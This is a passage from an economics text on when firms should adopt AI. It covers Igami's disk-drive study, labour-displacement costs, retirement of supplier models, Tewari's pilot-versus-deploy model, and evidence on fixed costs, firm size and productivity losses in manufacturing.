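Igami (2011), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, measured this effect among makers of computer disk drives between 1981 and 1998. As desktop computers moved from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives, established makers switched more slowly than new entrants. Companies that made only the larger drives had disappeared by the end of the century. The delay could have come from cannibalization, where new drives take sales from a firm's old ones, or from higher costs of innovating in large, old firms. The wish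 to pre-empt rivals should have made established makers switch sooner.

To separate these forces, Igami first estimated how readily buyers substituted one size for the other, and how much profit a firm would make for any given number of competitors. He then inferred the sunk cost of innovating from when firms actually did so, and simulated the industry with firms ignoring each force in turn. He found that established makers had strong reasons to pre-empt and a substantial cost advantage over entrants, but still delayed. Cannibalization explained at least 51% of the gap in timing, and Igami's 2013 draft gives the same estimate.

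Much of the delay in this industry made sense for companies protecting profitable products, although people often blame such delays on bureaucracy or timid managers. The result depends on the model's assumption that firms correctly foresee how the industry will develop, and it may not apply to every use of AI. An insurer that uses AI to handle claims more cheaply still sells the same policies, but a law firm that bills by the hour is more like a disk-drive maker, because software that does the work faster reduces the hours it can bill.

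### The best date for a firm and for society

The adoption date that is best for a firm can be too late for everyone else. In the waiting game, an insurer that adopts raises the value of the other insurer's position from $240,000 to $382,000 but receives none of that gain, so both wait too long. A firm's best date can also be too early if some of the costs of fast adoption fall on people outside the firm.

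Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, studied one such cost. The paper, published in November, assumes that AI will eventually automate 35% of labour tasks and that a tenth of this has already happened. Only the speed of the rest varies. Workers who lose their jobs retrain for other work, but the economy can retrain only so many at a time. If U workers are retraining and capacity is Z workers a year, the number who finish each year is

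Z × (1 − e^(−1.26U/Z)).

With almost no queue, a worker takes about ten months on average. When the number waiting is three times the yearly capacity, the average rises to about three years. Some workers leave the labour force, for example by retiring early or claiming disability insurance. They are more likely to leave when the queue is long and when many retrained workers arrive at once and push down wages in the jobs they move to.

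Levy Yeyati compared a slow transition, in which adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level, with a fast one that takes 4.4 years. Retraining capacity is 2.6% of the workforce a year, which equals the peak rate of job loss on the slow path. On that path, 8.0% of displaced workers leave the labour force for good, a share chosen to match an American survey of displaced workers. On the fast path, 26.0% leave for good. Both paths displace 31.5% of the workforce, so the share of all workers who leave permanently rises from about 2.5% to about 8%.

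Faster adoption also brings the productivity gains forward. To outweigh the lost output, full adoption would have to raise labour productivity by at least 12.0%, net of the cost of introducing the technology. The threshold falls to 7.2% if the free time of people who stop working is also counted, valued at 58% of the earnings they lose. Levy Yeyati compares these thresholds with gains of about 4.1% and 9.4%, based on lower and upper scenarios from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. At this capacity, the upper gain exceeds the 7.2% threshold but not the 12.0% one, and the lower gain falls short of both.

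A single firm has little reason to consider the queue. The table shows what one extra displaced worker costs on the slow path, in years of average earnings and in today's value.

| | At the peak of job losses | Five years later |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from the worker's own transition | 1.22 | 0.76 |
| Loss to others who are retraining | 1.29 | 0.46 |
| Total | 2.51 | 1.22 |

Waiting until five years after the peak saves society 1.29 years of earnings per worker, or about $90,000 if average earnings are $70,000. A firm that gains $50,000 per worker by automating at the peak instead will do so, although society would be better off if it waited. Making the firm compensate the workers it displaces would not change its decision, because their own loss is only about $32,000 greater at the peak. Most of the harm falls on other people in the queue.

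This comparison holds wages in the new jobs fixed and assumes that the firm's gain from adopting early is also society's gain. The two speeds of adoption are also assumptions, so the paper does not show that firms are adopting AI too fast. Its thresholds depend heavily on the share of tasks AI eventually takes over. The threshold that counts free time falls from 7.2% to 3.8% if that share is 25%, and rises to 9.9% if it is 45%.

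Less retraining capacity makes acceleration more harmful only up to a point. When retraining places are very scarce, many workers give up even on the slow path, so a faster one does less additional damage. With free time counted, the threshold is 3.4% at twice the reference capacity and rises to 9.0% at half of it, but falls to 7.6% at a sixth. Levy Yeyati treats capacity as a scenario because no one has measured it for the whole economy. About 37,000 displaced workers received training under the main US federal programme in its 2024 programme year, according to official records, but most people who change jobs do so by other routes.

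## Deploy, pilot or wait: the choice for enterprise AI

The importance of timing depends on what kind of AI a company buys. It can rent an assistant for its staff, build a model into one of its processes, or train a model of its own. The fixed cost, K, differs greatly between these options, and so does the share of K that the company must spend again when a better model comes out.

### Three kinds of AI spending

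Assistant seats usually have the smallest K. The supplier replaces the model behind the assistant, so a subscriber gets nearly all later improvements and gains little by waiting. At 10% interest, the insurer that spent $120,000 on training 200 employees needs the assistant to bring in about $12,000 a year more than its fees. If the benefit falls below the fees, the insurer can cancel. A large company may also have to connect the assistant to its own systems. McKinsey's 2023 *Estimated total cost of ownership for different archetypes* puts this cost at about $0.5 million for an off-the-shelf coding assistant, based on six people working for three to four months.

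Building AI into a workflow costs more. McKinsey estimated that building a customer-service chatbot on another company's model would take eight people nine months and cost about $2 million, which happens to equal the insurer's K. Running the model for 1,000 chats a day would cost about $0.2 million a year. A fall in the price of AI models would therefore save this company little unless setup also became cheaper.

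Training a custom model can cost even more. McKinsey puts the cost of tailoring an existing model at $2 million to $10 million, and Communications of the ACM cites a Gartner estimate of $8 million to $20 million up front for building one from scratch. Few companies have enough work to spread such a cost over. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* gives the example of a bakery whose five bakers spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. A camera system to do this would save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to customise. The article estimates that AI could profitably take over 23% of this kind of visual work across American businesses, measured by pay. That figure could reach 88% if suppliers built systems for whole industries and priced them competitively. The bakery may therefore do best to wait until a supplier has paid the fixed cost, K.

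A custom model can also lose its advantage quickly. In 2024 Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, reported that its own models beat leading general ones on its test of legal tasks, producing 74% of an expert lawyer's finished work. Less than a year later, Harvey (2025) reported that seven newer models outperformed that original system once fitted into the company's software. Without that fitting, general models' scores on the test rose from 60% for the 2024 generation to 90% for GPT-5's, according to Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026). Harvey had also worked with OpenAI on a separate case-law model, adding the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of data, but these scores do not show how that model compared with later ones. The test remained useful, since Harvey kept using it to compare new models.

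Customer service provides a counterexample. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* describes replacing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in the company's support software with a model Intercom had trained on its own data. At one large gaming customer, the share of issues the software resolved rose overnight from 68% to 75%. Intercom says the new model resolves more issues than any other available and costs far less to run. These are the seller's own figures, and part of the increase may reflect the age of Sonnet 4, which was a few months from retirement. But Intercom has the scale that the bakery lacks, because it handles the same kind of conversation for many businesses.

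Research by Flavio Calvino and Luca Fontanelli, as described by MIT FutureTech, found that French firms that develop their own AI get a productivity boost from it. These firms tend to be larger and newer than firms that buy AI, and they already own more of the necessary IT, so their results are a poor guide for a company without those advantages. Forrester's *The Market Is Finally Making Fine-Tuned Models Happen* argues that open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, are making custom models affordable to more companies. That will make some projects profitable, but a company that expects the cost to keep falling has a reason to wait.

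### What happens when the supplier retires a model

A company that builds on a supplier's model cannot always keep the version it installed. OpenAI plans to switch off the original GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, 16 months after its release, with six months' notice. Fine-tuned versions stop working when their base model does, and from 6 January 2027 customers cannot start new fine-tuning jobs on OpenAI's self-serve platform. In the adoption models in earlier sections, an adopter can run its old version forever, but here it loses the system if it cannot move to the new version.

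Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, measured how much code such a move requires by searching the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that software projects made when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google retired a model. Two researchers checked a sample of 300 changes by hand. The typical change was small, but more complex applications needed larger ones.

| What the application does | Median lines of code added |
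|---|---|
| Only sends prompts to the model | 6 |
| Uses the model as an agent that calls other tools | 63 |
| Retrieves documents for the model to read | 155 |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 693 |

The last figure rests on 62 cases. In the smaller sample that the researchers checked, the three more complex kinds of application needed between 224 and 411 lines. Kim estimates that 82% of all changes came after the shutdown date, and in the checked sample about 40% of these late changes repaired something that had stopped working. The projects are open source. In companies' internal systems, a failure might cost more and managers might plan further ahead.

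Programmers often recommend an abstraction layer, a piece of code that sits between an application and the model so that either can change without the other. Only about 3% of the changes involved an application that already had one. Kim concludes that a layer makes the repair smaller but no more likely to be done on time. His raw figures don't clearly show that repairs are smaller, because the median was 20 lines with a layer and 8 without, but applications with a layer are probably more complex to begin with.

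Counting lines of code leaves out the work of testing. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a change of model at Verint, a company whose question-answering system handles 5.3 million chats a month. Verint has faced such changes roughly every 12 months. This time it tested 11 candidates to replace Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, checking whether each followed the required format, how often it answered correctly or declined to answer, how fast it was and where it was available. Three people graded 146 answers by hand so the company would know how far to trust its automatic grading.

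Verint chose Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, for most of the work. It was cheaper than the old model and answered correctly more often, by an estimated 10 percentage points on one set of questions and 6 on another. The prompt written for the old model worked about as well as versions that Verint adapted for another candidate, so little of the earlier work was lost. In the report's terms, upgrade capture was high, though Verint had to pay for the testing. It can reuse its hand-graded answers next time. Anthropic tells developers that teams with automated tests can move to a new model in days, instead of facing the weeks of testing that other teams do.

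A more difficult case arose in early 2026, when President Trump ordered the US government to stop using Anthropic's models and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out (Fortune, 2026). The Star's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reports that Palantir, a defence software company, had written prompts and workflows for its Maven system around Claude and would have to rebuild parts of the software. Yet in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir says swapping one model for another is simple. Both accounts may be right, because installing a new model is only one step in replacing the old one. Until shortly before the order, Claude had also been the only model authorised for classified work, so part of the six months may have been for approving its successors.

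### Tewari's model

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) combines upgrade capture with a company's own skill at using AI, and adds a pilot to the usual choice between adopting and waiting. Gaurav Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI and business software, and he discloses that he may hold investments the paper's themes could affect. His numbers are illustrative and do not estimate any real company's costs or returns.

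The model has two dates, now and later. At each date, a company that has AI in operation earns

A × c × m,

where A is the importance of the task, c is the company's capability and m is the frontier, meaning how useful the best available AI is. Capability covers things like clean data, staff who know the system's weaknesses and a way of checking its output. The company can't acquire it by waiting for a better model. Because the two multiply, a better model is worth more to a company with more capability.

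Tewari's company knows today's frontier, m, but not the later one, M, whose average is E[M]. The discount factor δ = 1/(1 + r) converts later money into its value today. The company has three choices.

If it deploys, it pays K now and starts earning at once. Running the system raises its capability by d, and the system captures a share s of any improvement in the frontier. Deploying is worth

Acm − K + δA(c + d) × [m + s(E[M] − m)].

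If it waits, it pays nothing now. At the later date it sees M and pays K only if the system would earn more than that. Waiting is worth

δ × the average of max(AcM − K, 0),

where "max" means the larger of the two amounts, so the company never earns less than zero.

If it runs a pilot, it pays a smaller cost, p, and earns nothing yet, but its capability rises by ℓ. It then makes the same later decision with the higher capability. The pilot is worth

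−p + δ × the average of max(A(c + ℓ)M − K, 0).

In Tewari's main example, A = 1, c = 0.8, m = 1, K = 2 and δ = 0.95. Deployment adds d = 0.2 to capability, and a pilot costs p = 0.12 and adds ℓ = 0.4. If one unit is $1 million, the changeover would cost the insurer its usual $2 million and earn it $800,000 in the first period, and a pilot would cost $120,000.

Suppose the insurer expects the frontier to rise from 1 to 1.8, and its system would capture a fifth of the improvement. The installed system would then operate at 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.16. Deploying now is worth

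0.8 − 2 + 0.95 × 1.0 × 1.16 = −0.098,

a loss of $98,000. If the system captured four-fifths of the improvement, it would operate at 1.64, and deploying would be worth 0.358.

The value of the insurer's other two choices depends on how likely different values of M are. Tewari assumes that the frontier never falls and that its improvement has a lognormal distribution, so large jumps are possible but rare. If the insurer waits, its capability stays at 0.8 and it will deploy only if M is above 2/0.8 = 2.5. The chance of that is about 5%, so waiting is worth only 0.014. After a pilot, its capability is 1.2 and it will deploy if M is above 1.67, which has a 57% chance. The pilot is worth 0.117 after its cost.

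| Expected frontier | Upgrade capture | Deploy | Pilot | Wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.054 | −0.103 | 0.000 | Deploy |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 | Pilot |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 | Deploy |
| 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 | Pilot |
| 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 | Deploy |

With an expected frontier of 1.8, the insurer should deploy now if upgrade capture is above about 0.48. Below that, it should run the pilot.

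When progress at the frontier is more uncertain but the same on average, pilots and waiting become more valuable because the insurer can decline to deploy if progress is disappointing. In this example, doubling the spread raises the value of waiting from 0.014 to about 0.10 and the value of the pilot from 0.117 to about 0.25. The value of deploying now doesn't change, because good and bad surprises cancel out for a company that has already paid. Deploying now is still the best choice at a capture of 0.8.

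### Why faster progress can delay commitment

One might expect a company to commit sooner if it expects better AI. Tewari shows that it may instead do best to hold back. A company that has deployed gets only the share s of any extra progress, while one that has run a pilot gets all of it, provided that it goes on to deploy. The pilot therefore gains more from a small rise in the expected frontier if

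(c + ℓ) × the chance of deploying later > s × (c + d).

In the example, the left side is 1.2 × 0.57, or about 0.69, and the right side is s, because c + d is 1. If upgrade capture is below 0.69, a slightly faster frontier helps the pilot more than it helps deployment.

The effect can change the insurer's decision. Suppose its upgrade capture is 0.7. If it expects the frontier to reach 1.4, it should deploy, because deploying is worth 0.016, waiting is worth almost nothing and a pilot would lose money. If it expects the frontier to reach 2.4, the value of deploying rises to 0.681, but deploying is no longer the best choice because a pilot is worth 0.726.

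This does not happen at every step. The capture the insurer needs to justify deploying is about 0.66 when the expected frontier is 1.4, falls to 0.48 at 1.8, and rises to 0.73 at 2.4. Moderate progress raises an installed system's earnings while a later deployment is still in doubt. Once progress is fast enough that the insurer would almost certainly deploy after a pilot, the pilot offers nearly the full improvement. Tewari presents this pattern as a feature of his numbers and does not claim that it holds in general.

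### When a pilot is worth its cost

In this model, a firm pays for a pilot in order to learn. The pilot is better than waiting if its cost, p, is less than the amount by which the extra capability raises the value of the later decision. In the example, that amount is 0.95 × (0.249 − 0.014), or about 0.223. The insurer should therefore pay up to $223,000 for a pilot that would raise its capability from 0.8 to 1.2, and nothing for one that would leave it unchanged.

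About three-quarters of this value comes from cases where M falls between 1.67 and 2.5 and the insurer can deploy profitably only because of what it learned. The rest comes from cases where M is above 2.5 and the insurer would have deployed anyway, but earns more with what it learned.

What a company learns from a pilot must still be useful after the model changes. Suppose the insurer spends its pilot adjusting prompts until one model handles 50 sample claims perfectly. If the supplier retires that model the next year, the insurer may have little left but an impressive demonstration. It would learn more of lasting use by finding out which claims need human judgement, whether it can lawfully use its old files, and how to tell a good decision from a bad one. Tewari also advises companies to decide in advance which results would lead them to deploy and which would lead them to stop.

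### What Tewari's model leaves out

Tewari assumes that a company learns twice as much from a pilot as from full deployment (0.4 against 0.2). He concedes that it may learn more from deployment, which exposes it to real working conditions. If learning were 0.2 for both, the pilot in the main example would be worth −0.045 instead of 0.117, and waiting would be the best choice when upgrade capture is low. The advice to "pilot early" depends on an assumption that may well be wrong for many companies, especially where the hard cases appear only at scale.

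The model also stops after two dates, so a company that deploys at the later date must recover all of K in a single period. Suppose instead that every system ran for one more period, with the frontier and each company's capability unchanged. At an expected frontier of 1.8 and a capture of 0.8, deploying now would be worth 1.84 and the pilot 1.98, so the pilot would become the better choice. The extra period gives the company more time to benefit from its greater capability and the better version. If the company learned only 0.2 from the pilot, deploying now would still be better, at 1.84 against 1.31.

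A real pilot may also show that the whole idea is a mistake. In Tewari's model, the company knows beforehand how much it will learn, and a pilot never reveals such a mistake. Including that possibility would make pilots more valuable. But upgrade capture costs nothing in the model, whereas Verint had to pay for testing, and a more adaptable system may be slower or more expensive to build. Tewari also leaves out running costs and races between rivals. He treats competition only as an optional charge for delay, which he subtracts from the values of piloting and waiting.

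Progress in AI is also uneven across tasks, which a single number for the frontier cannot represent. A new model might be much better at reading handwritten claims but no better at judging fraud. The insurer could then sensibly deploy AI in one part of the department while running a pilot in another.

Tewari checks some of his results in a second model, where the frontier moves continuously and the company deploys at a hurdle like McDonald and Siegel's. In this model, greater capability and upgrade capture lower the hurdle, and uncertainty raises it. But the model has no pilots, so it does not test his main recommendation.

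### Splitting K into lasting work and work for one model

The evidence from Harvey and Verint suggests that K has two parts. Tests, clean data and a map of the process remain useful when the model changes, while prompts, workarounds and fine-tuning may not. A company can use this difference to decide what to start now, even if it should wait before going live.

Suppose the insurer spends $0.6 million of its $2 million on data, tests and process mapping, and that this cost is the same whichever year it deploys. The other $1.4 million, for fitting the system to today's model, falls at a continuous rate of 30% a year because newer models need fewer workarounds and can write more of the connecting code themselves. The 30% is an assumption, though Harvey found that new models became much easier to fit into its software as general models improved. The interest rate, r, is 10%, and the yearly benefit,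 b, continues indefinitely once the system is live.

By the rule for a falling cost, the insurer should go live when b equals the interest on all of K plus the yearly fall in K. Writing T for the cost of fitting the system to the current model, in millions, this is

b = 0.1 × (0.6 + T) + 0.3 × T = 0.06 + 0.4T.

With T at $1.4 million, the hurdle today is $620,000 a year. A company that treated the whole $2 million as falling at 30% would set the hurdle at $800,000 and wait too often.

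| Yearly benefit | Best date to go live | Value if live now | Value at the best date |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900,000 | Now | $7.00 million | $7.00 million |
| $500,000 | In about 10 months | $3.00 million | $3.05 million |
| $300,000 | In about 2.8 years | $1.00 million | $1.36 million |

At $500,000 a year, the insurer should wait for T to fall to 1.1, which takes ln(1.4/1.1)/0.3 = 0.80 years. But cleaning up old claim files and writing tests can easily take ten months, in which case the insurer must start today. Paying for this work early costs some interest, which moves the best adoption date by only about two weeks. At $300,000 a year, the same ten months of work can wait for about two years, unless the clean data would be useful for something else.

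These dates assume that the insurer fits the system to a model only once. Suppose instead that the supplier retires today's model in a year. With a benefit of $900,000 a year, an insurer that goes live now rather than in a year gains about $856,000 in benefits, in today's money, and pays about $519,000 more for the changeover. It comes out ahead by about $338,000 if all its fitting work carries over to the next model. If none of it does, the insurer must pay about $938,000 to redo the work and ends up about $600,000 worse off than if it had waited. It breaks even if it has to redo about 36% of the work. Some application types in Kim's table could easily need more rework than that and others less, and an insurer with a benefit of $500,000 a year would do better to wait the extra two months for the new model.

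### The case for going live now

Companies that wait give up benefits they can never recover, and they may get little in return. In the table, waiting ten months adds only $45,000 to the value of a $3 million project. If the insurer waits because it believes the benefit is $500,000 a year, when it is actually $900,000, it loses about $264,000. If it deploys now, it can still replace the model later. Verint did this without rewriting its prompt and got a cheaper, more accurate system. The insurer's staff will also learn things from daily use that they couldn't learn from any forecast of next year's models, and the company may get ahead of a rival.

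But the same calculation looks very different if the benefit might be small. At $100,000 a year, the insurer would lose $1 million by going live now. Good results on general tests don't rule this out, because the benefit also depends on the number of claims and on how long staff spend checking the answers. A pilot could reveal the problem for a fraction of K. Verint's experience may also make moving quickly look better than it would be for other companies. Its system had been in use for over two years and it had a clear standard for a correct answer, and a company with neither would find it harder to switch models safely. So the case for going live now is strongest where a company can already see the benefit in its own work and most of what K pays for will still be usable with the next model.

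### The case for deferring

In *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation* (One Useful Thing, early 2024), Ethan Mollick compares AI projects to a journey to Barnard's Star, six light years away. The trip would take 12,000 years with today's rockets, but a fusion engine might cut that to less than 50, so a crew that leaves now would arrive long after one that waits for the better engine. Mollick had spent years building games that teach business skills, along with software tools for making them. He writes that "we could have waited," since GPT-4 could later do much of the same with a prompt.

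Harvey's early lead in legal AI disappeared in much the same way. Mollick also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apparently warned entrepreneurs against building around GPT-4's limitations, because GPT-5 would remove most of them. That advice is sound for the $1.4 million in the insurer's budget, because a company should not pay much to make the current model do a job that it can expect the next one to do unaided.

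The comparison with space travel is flawed, as a reader's comment below the essay points out, because an AI project can adopt a new model and keep its data, tests and understanding of the problem, whereas a crew that has left cannot fit a new engine. Mollick says he could not have got AI to build a good game without his years of experience building games. He also warns that progress may stop sooner than people expect. Harvey's scores show that it continued after 2024, but a company that defers is still betting on the pace of improvement in its own kind of work.

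The insurer with a benefit of $500,000 a year can accept both arguments. It can spend the $0.6 million now and hold back the $1.4 million for ten months, as long as it sets a date for the decision and meanwhile does only work that would suit any supplier's model. For an insurer with a benefit of $900,000 a year and little to redo, waiting those ten months would be a waste.

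## Evidence on whether fixed costs delay adoption

If fixed costs delay adoption, larger firms should adopt before smaller ones, because they can spread the cost over more work. Adopters should also lose some output while they switch to the new technology, and firms should hold back most where the benefits are hardest to predict. Economists have tested some of these predictions for AI, with mixed results. Much of the best evidence concerns the image-recognition and forecasting systems that factories used before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, rather than the assistants and agents that firms buy now.

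### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the survey results by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the share that had used AI rising from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) broke the figures down by firm size, averaging six surveys up to 4 October.

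| Employees | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

These figures are not comparable with those from before November 2025, when the Bureau stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about its use in any business function. Under the new wording, use among the largest firms rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 41% in October, so the small fall in the summer of 2025 does not seem to have been the start of a lasting decline. Later figures may not be comparable with these either, because the survey began asking about "Super Intelligence" on 19 October 2026, after an executive order.

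Other measures are much higher. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms use AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of American businesses in the payment company Ramp's data paid for an AI product in September. It also cites a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI, but more than a third of them worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figure of 18% of firms at the end of 2025 with a survey of individuals, 41% of whom used generative AI for work. An employee who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email counts in the second survey, but the owner may not consider that use of AI by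 the business.

Most of this use is probably cheap to start. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of AI-using firms apply it in only one to three business functions, most often sales and marketing, and least often distribution, production and sourcing. Employees who use generative AI most often use it to write or edit. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. A firm can do all this with a few subscriptions and some training, so we can learn little from the headline rates about projects like the insurer's $2 million claims system.

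### Larger firms and shared costs

Computer vision, in which software interprets images, is useful for studying the effect of fixed costs because a firm often has to train or fine-tune a model for each particular job. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model in which each task has a fixed cost of this kind. It estimates the cost from a fine-tuning experiment and matches the economic model to American data for 2023. The projection is that, as computing gets cheaper, computer vision will reach 23% of firms, employing 60% of workers, by 2035. The average adopter would then have about five times as many employees as the average non-adopter.

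Lashkari and colleagues find that scale accounts for about 63% of the variation between tasks in how well AI compares with human labour. The March 2026 draft of *AI and Scale* put the share at roughly three-quarters, so the figure evidently depends on details of the model. The figure also cannot prove that fixed costs delay adoption, because that is an assumption of the model. It is better evidence of how large the effect would be if the assumption is right.

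*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) adds that a firm chooses how accurate its system should be as well as whether to have one. A model's accuracy improves with more data and computing, but each further improvement costs more than the last. A more accurate model leaves less uncertainty for people to resolve, so they spend less time on the task.

An invented example shows why this matters for scale. Over the life of an AI system, an insurer would spend $2 million in today's money on having its staff assess photographs of damaged cars. Halving the system's error rate multiplies its training cost by eight.

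| Error rate | Training cost | Work taken over | Net saving, one insurer | Net saving, 20 insurers together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $10,000 | 60% | $1.19 million | $24.0 million |
| 4% | $80,000 | 75% | $1.42 million | $29.9 million |
| 2% | $640,000 | 85% | $1.06 million | $33.4 million |
| 1% | $5.12 million | 100% | −$3.12 million | $34.9 million |

The insurer does best to stop at an error rate of 4% and keep people doing a quarter of the work. A supplier serving 20 such insurers would pay for the most accurate version, because it trains the model only once. An insurer with less than about $17,000 of this work would not buy even the cheapest version on its own.

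Li and colleagues apply this reasoning to 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations. They asked 3,778 workers and other experts how accurate each task has to be, and used GPT-4o to break the tasks into parts. They conclude that firms acting alone would find it worthwhile to automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for these tasks, and that most of the saving would come from partial automation. The share rises substantially if one supplier can serve every firm that does the task. Brookings gave a higher estimate of 23% for similar work, so the exact share is uncertain, but in both cases sharing the fixed cost makes a large difference.

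Both papers calculate what firms ought to do. *How many Years Does It Take for AI Adopting Firms to Realize Productivity Effects?* (Nam, 2025) examines what firms have done, using a yearly government survey of South Korean companies, mostly with at least 50 employees. The share of firms using AI rose from 1.4% in 2017 to 6.4% in 2023, while the share of workers employed by those firms rose from 7.7% to 23.3%. About 30% of the adopters were among the largest tenth of firms in their industry, but only 16% were among the most productive tenth. Adoption was therefore much more closely associated with size than with productivity.

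The order of adoption also fits the rule that smaller firms adopt later when the cost is falling. About 75% of firms adopting AI for the first time in 2019 were larger than the median firm in their industry, compared with 59% in 2023. The average Korean adopter had about 5.9 times as many workers as the average non-adopter in 2017, and about 4.4 times as many in 2023. Calvino and Fontanelli find that French firms that build their own AI are larger than those that buy it, which is also consistent with building having the higher fixed cost.

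A big firm would be more likely to use AI somewhere even if there were no fixed costs. If each ten-person department had an independent 5% chance of using AI, a firm with one department would have a 5% chance of reporting AI use in a survey, and a firm with 20 would have a 64% chance. Large firms may also hear about new technology sooner or find it easier to borrow. A link between firm size and adoption is therefore weak evidence for fixed costs on its own.

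Comparing types of AI helps somewhat to distinguish these explanations. If fixed costs delay adoption, size should matter less for technology that is cheap to start using. In the United States, where the Census figures count any use of AI, Bonney and colleagues found that 18% of firms used it around the start of 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment. The average adopter was therefore only about twice the size of the average non-adopter, although the American survey includes far more tiny firms than the Korean one. In Willison's breakdown, firms with one to four employees use AI slightly more than firms with five to nine. A fixed cost does not explain that difference, but it is easier to understand if an owner can open a chatbot without changing how anyone else works.

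### Output lost in the changeover

American manufacturers provide the most detailed evidence on what adopting AI costs. McElheran, Yang and colleagues helped the Census Bureau design a survey of factories for 2021 and matched about 28,500 plants to their production records (*The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, 2025). They scored each plant on how widely it used AI across six business functions, such as quality control and sales forecasting, and across technologies such as machine vision.

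McElheran and colleagues found that a plant one standard deviation higher on the AI score had about 10% more value added, after accounting for its use of other data analysis. The advantage disappears once they also account for size and industry. When they include the plant's equipment and buildings as well, a one-standard-deviation higher AI score is associated with 1.3% lower total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the inputs a plant uses.

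Even this comparison may make AI look better than it is, because better-run plants may be more likely to adopt it. McElheran and colleagues therefore looked for a factor that affects productivity only through AI use, and chose whether the plant's manager reported a lack of AI expertise. Plants whose managers did not report a lack scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on AI use, and their labour productivity was about 6% lower. If the additional AI use caused the whole difference, an increase of a full standard deviation would cut labour productivity by more than half. The same method gives a fall of about 44% in total factor productivity and a loss of about $11 million in profit, roughly what an average plant in the sample earned in a year.

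The method multiplies a small difference by about twelve, so it also multiplies any error in that difference. If the plants without a skills gap were 2% less productive for some unrelated reason, the true fall in labour productivity would be about 41%, not 54%. McElheran and colleagues checked for this by looking at plants where AI expertise did not lead to more AI use, such as workshops that make small custom batches. Expertise made no significant difference to productivity in those plants either, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out the problem in other plants.

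The 44% loss is also an estimate for an unusual group, the roughly 3% of plants in the sample that would adopt AI only if they already had the necessary experts on staff. It excludes plants that expect to gain so much from AI that they would hire the experts, and plants that would not adopt it even with experts on staff. The plants it covers were 60% less likely than average to be highly digitised, so they probably had poor data for an AI system to learn from. A typical adopter should not expect a loss that large. But a fixed cost could sway only plants close to the adoption hurdle, and for them adopting early seems to have caused a very large loss.

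The range between 1.3% and 44% is wide enough to reverse an investment decision. The insurer with 100,000 claims spends $2 million a year on claims staff. If their productivity fell by 1.3% for a year, the same work would cost about $27,000 more, which is small next to a K of $2 million. If it fell by 44%, the work would cost about $1.6 million more, which is several times the project's net present value of $270,000.

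### Recovery, and who loses most

McElheran and colleagues also followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms over time, comparing each firm with its own past. Between 2012 and 2017, an increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with a fall of about 2% in productivity. Firms that used more AI in 2017 then grew slightly faster than others through 2021. One standard deviation more AI use was associated with 0.8% more growth in employment, 0.5% more in revenue and 0.3% more in revenue per worker.

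They call this pattern a J-curve, a dip followed by a rise. It supports the idea that adoption hurts a firm at first and benefits it later, but the rise is small. If the two measures of productivity are comparable, the average firm had recovered less than a fifth of its loss by 2021. The growth figures also cover only firms that survived, so they probably overstate the recovery. The data cannot show when, or whether, the average adopter came out ahead.

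Young firms did much better than old ones. McElheran and colleagues estimate that from 2012 to 2017, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use raised productivity by about 3% at a five-year-old firm and lowered it by about 2% at a 25-year-old firm. The effect changed from a gain to a loss at an age of about 13 years. Firms whose strategy was to expand into new markets also lost less.

In Pavlova's model, a firm with more expertise in its old methods has more to lose when it changes, which may help explain why older plants lost productivity when they adopted AI. In the factory data, plants at least 25 years old gave up established management practices when they adopted AI. Fewer of their ordinary employees reviewed performance figures or knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues combined their results with an experiment on management in Indian factories, and calculate that giving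 up these practices could account for about half of the older plants' productivity loss. AI adoption also led plants to hold more half-finished goods, buy more robots and employ fewer people in the short run.

Part of the loss at one plant may be an investment for the rest of the company, in which case a manager who looked only at that plant's accounts would overstate the company's loss. Labour productivity at plants without AI was about 40% higher when the firm's other plants used it, estimated by the same method as the 44% loss. The size of this estimate is less convincing, because it depends on the same assumption about expertise.

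### No measurable gain in Korea

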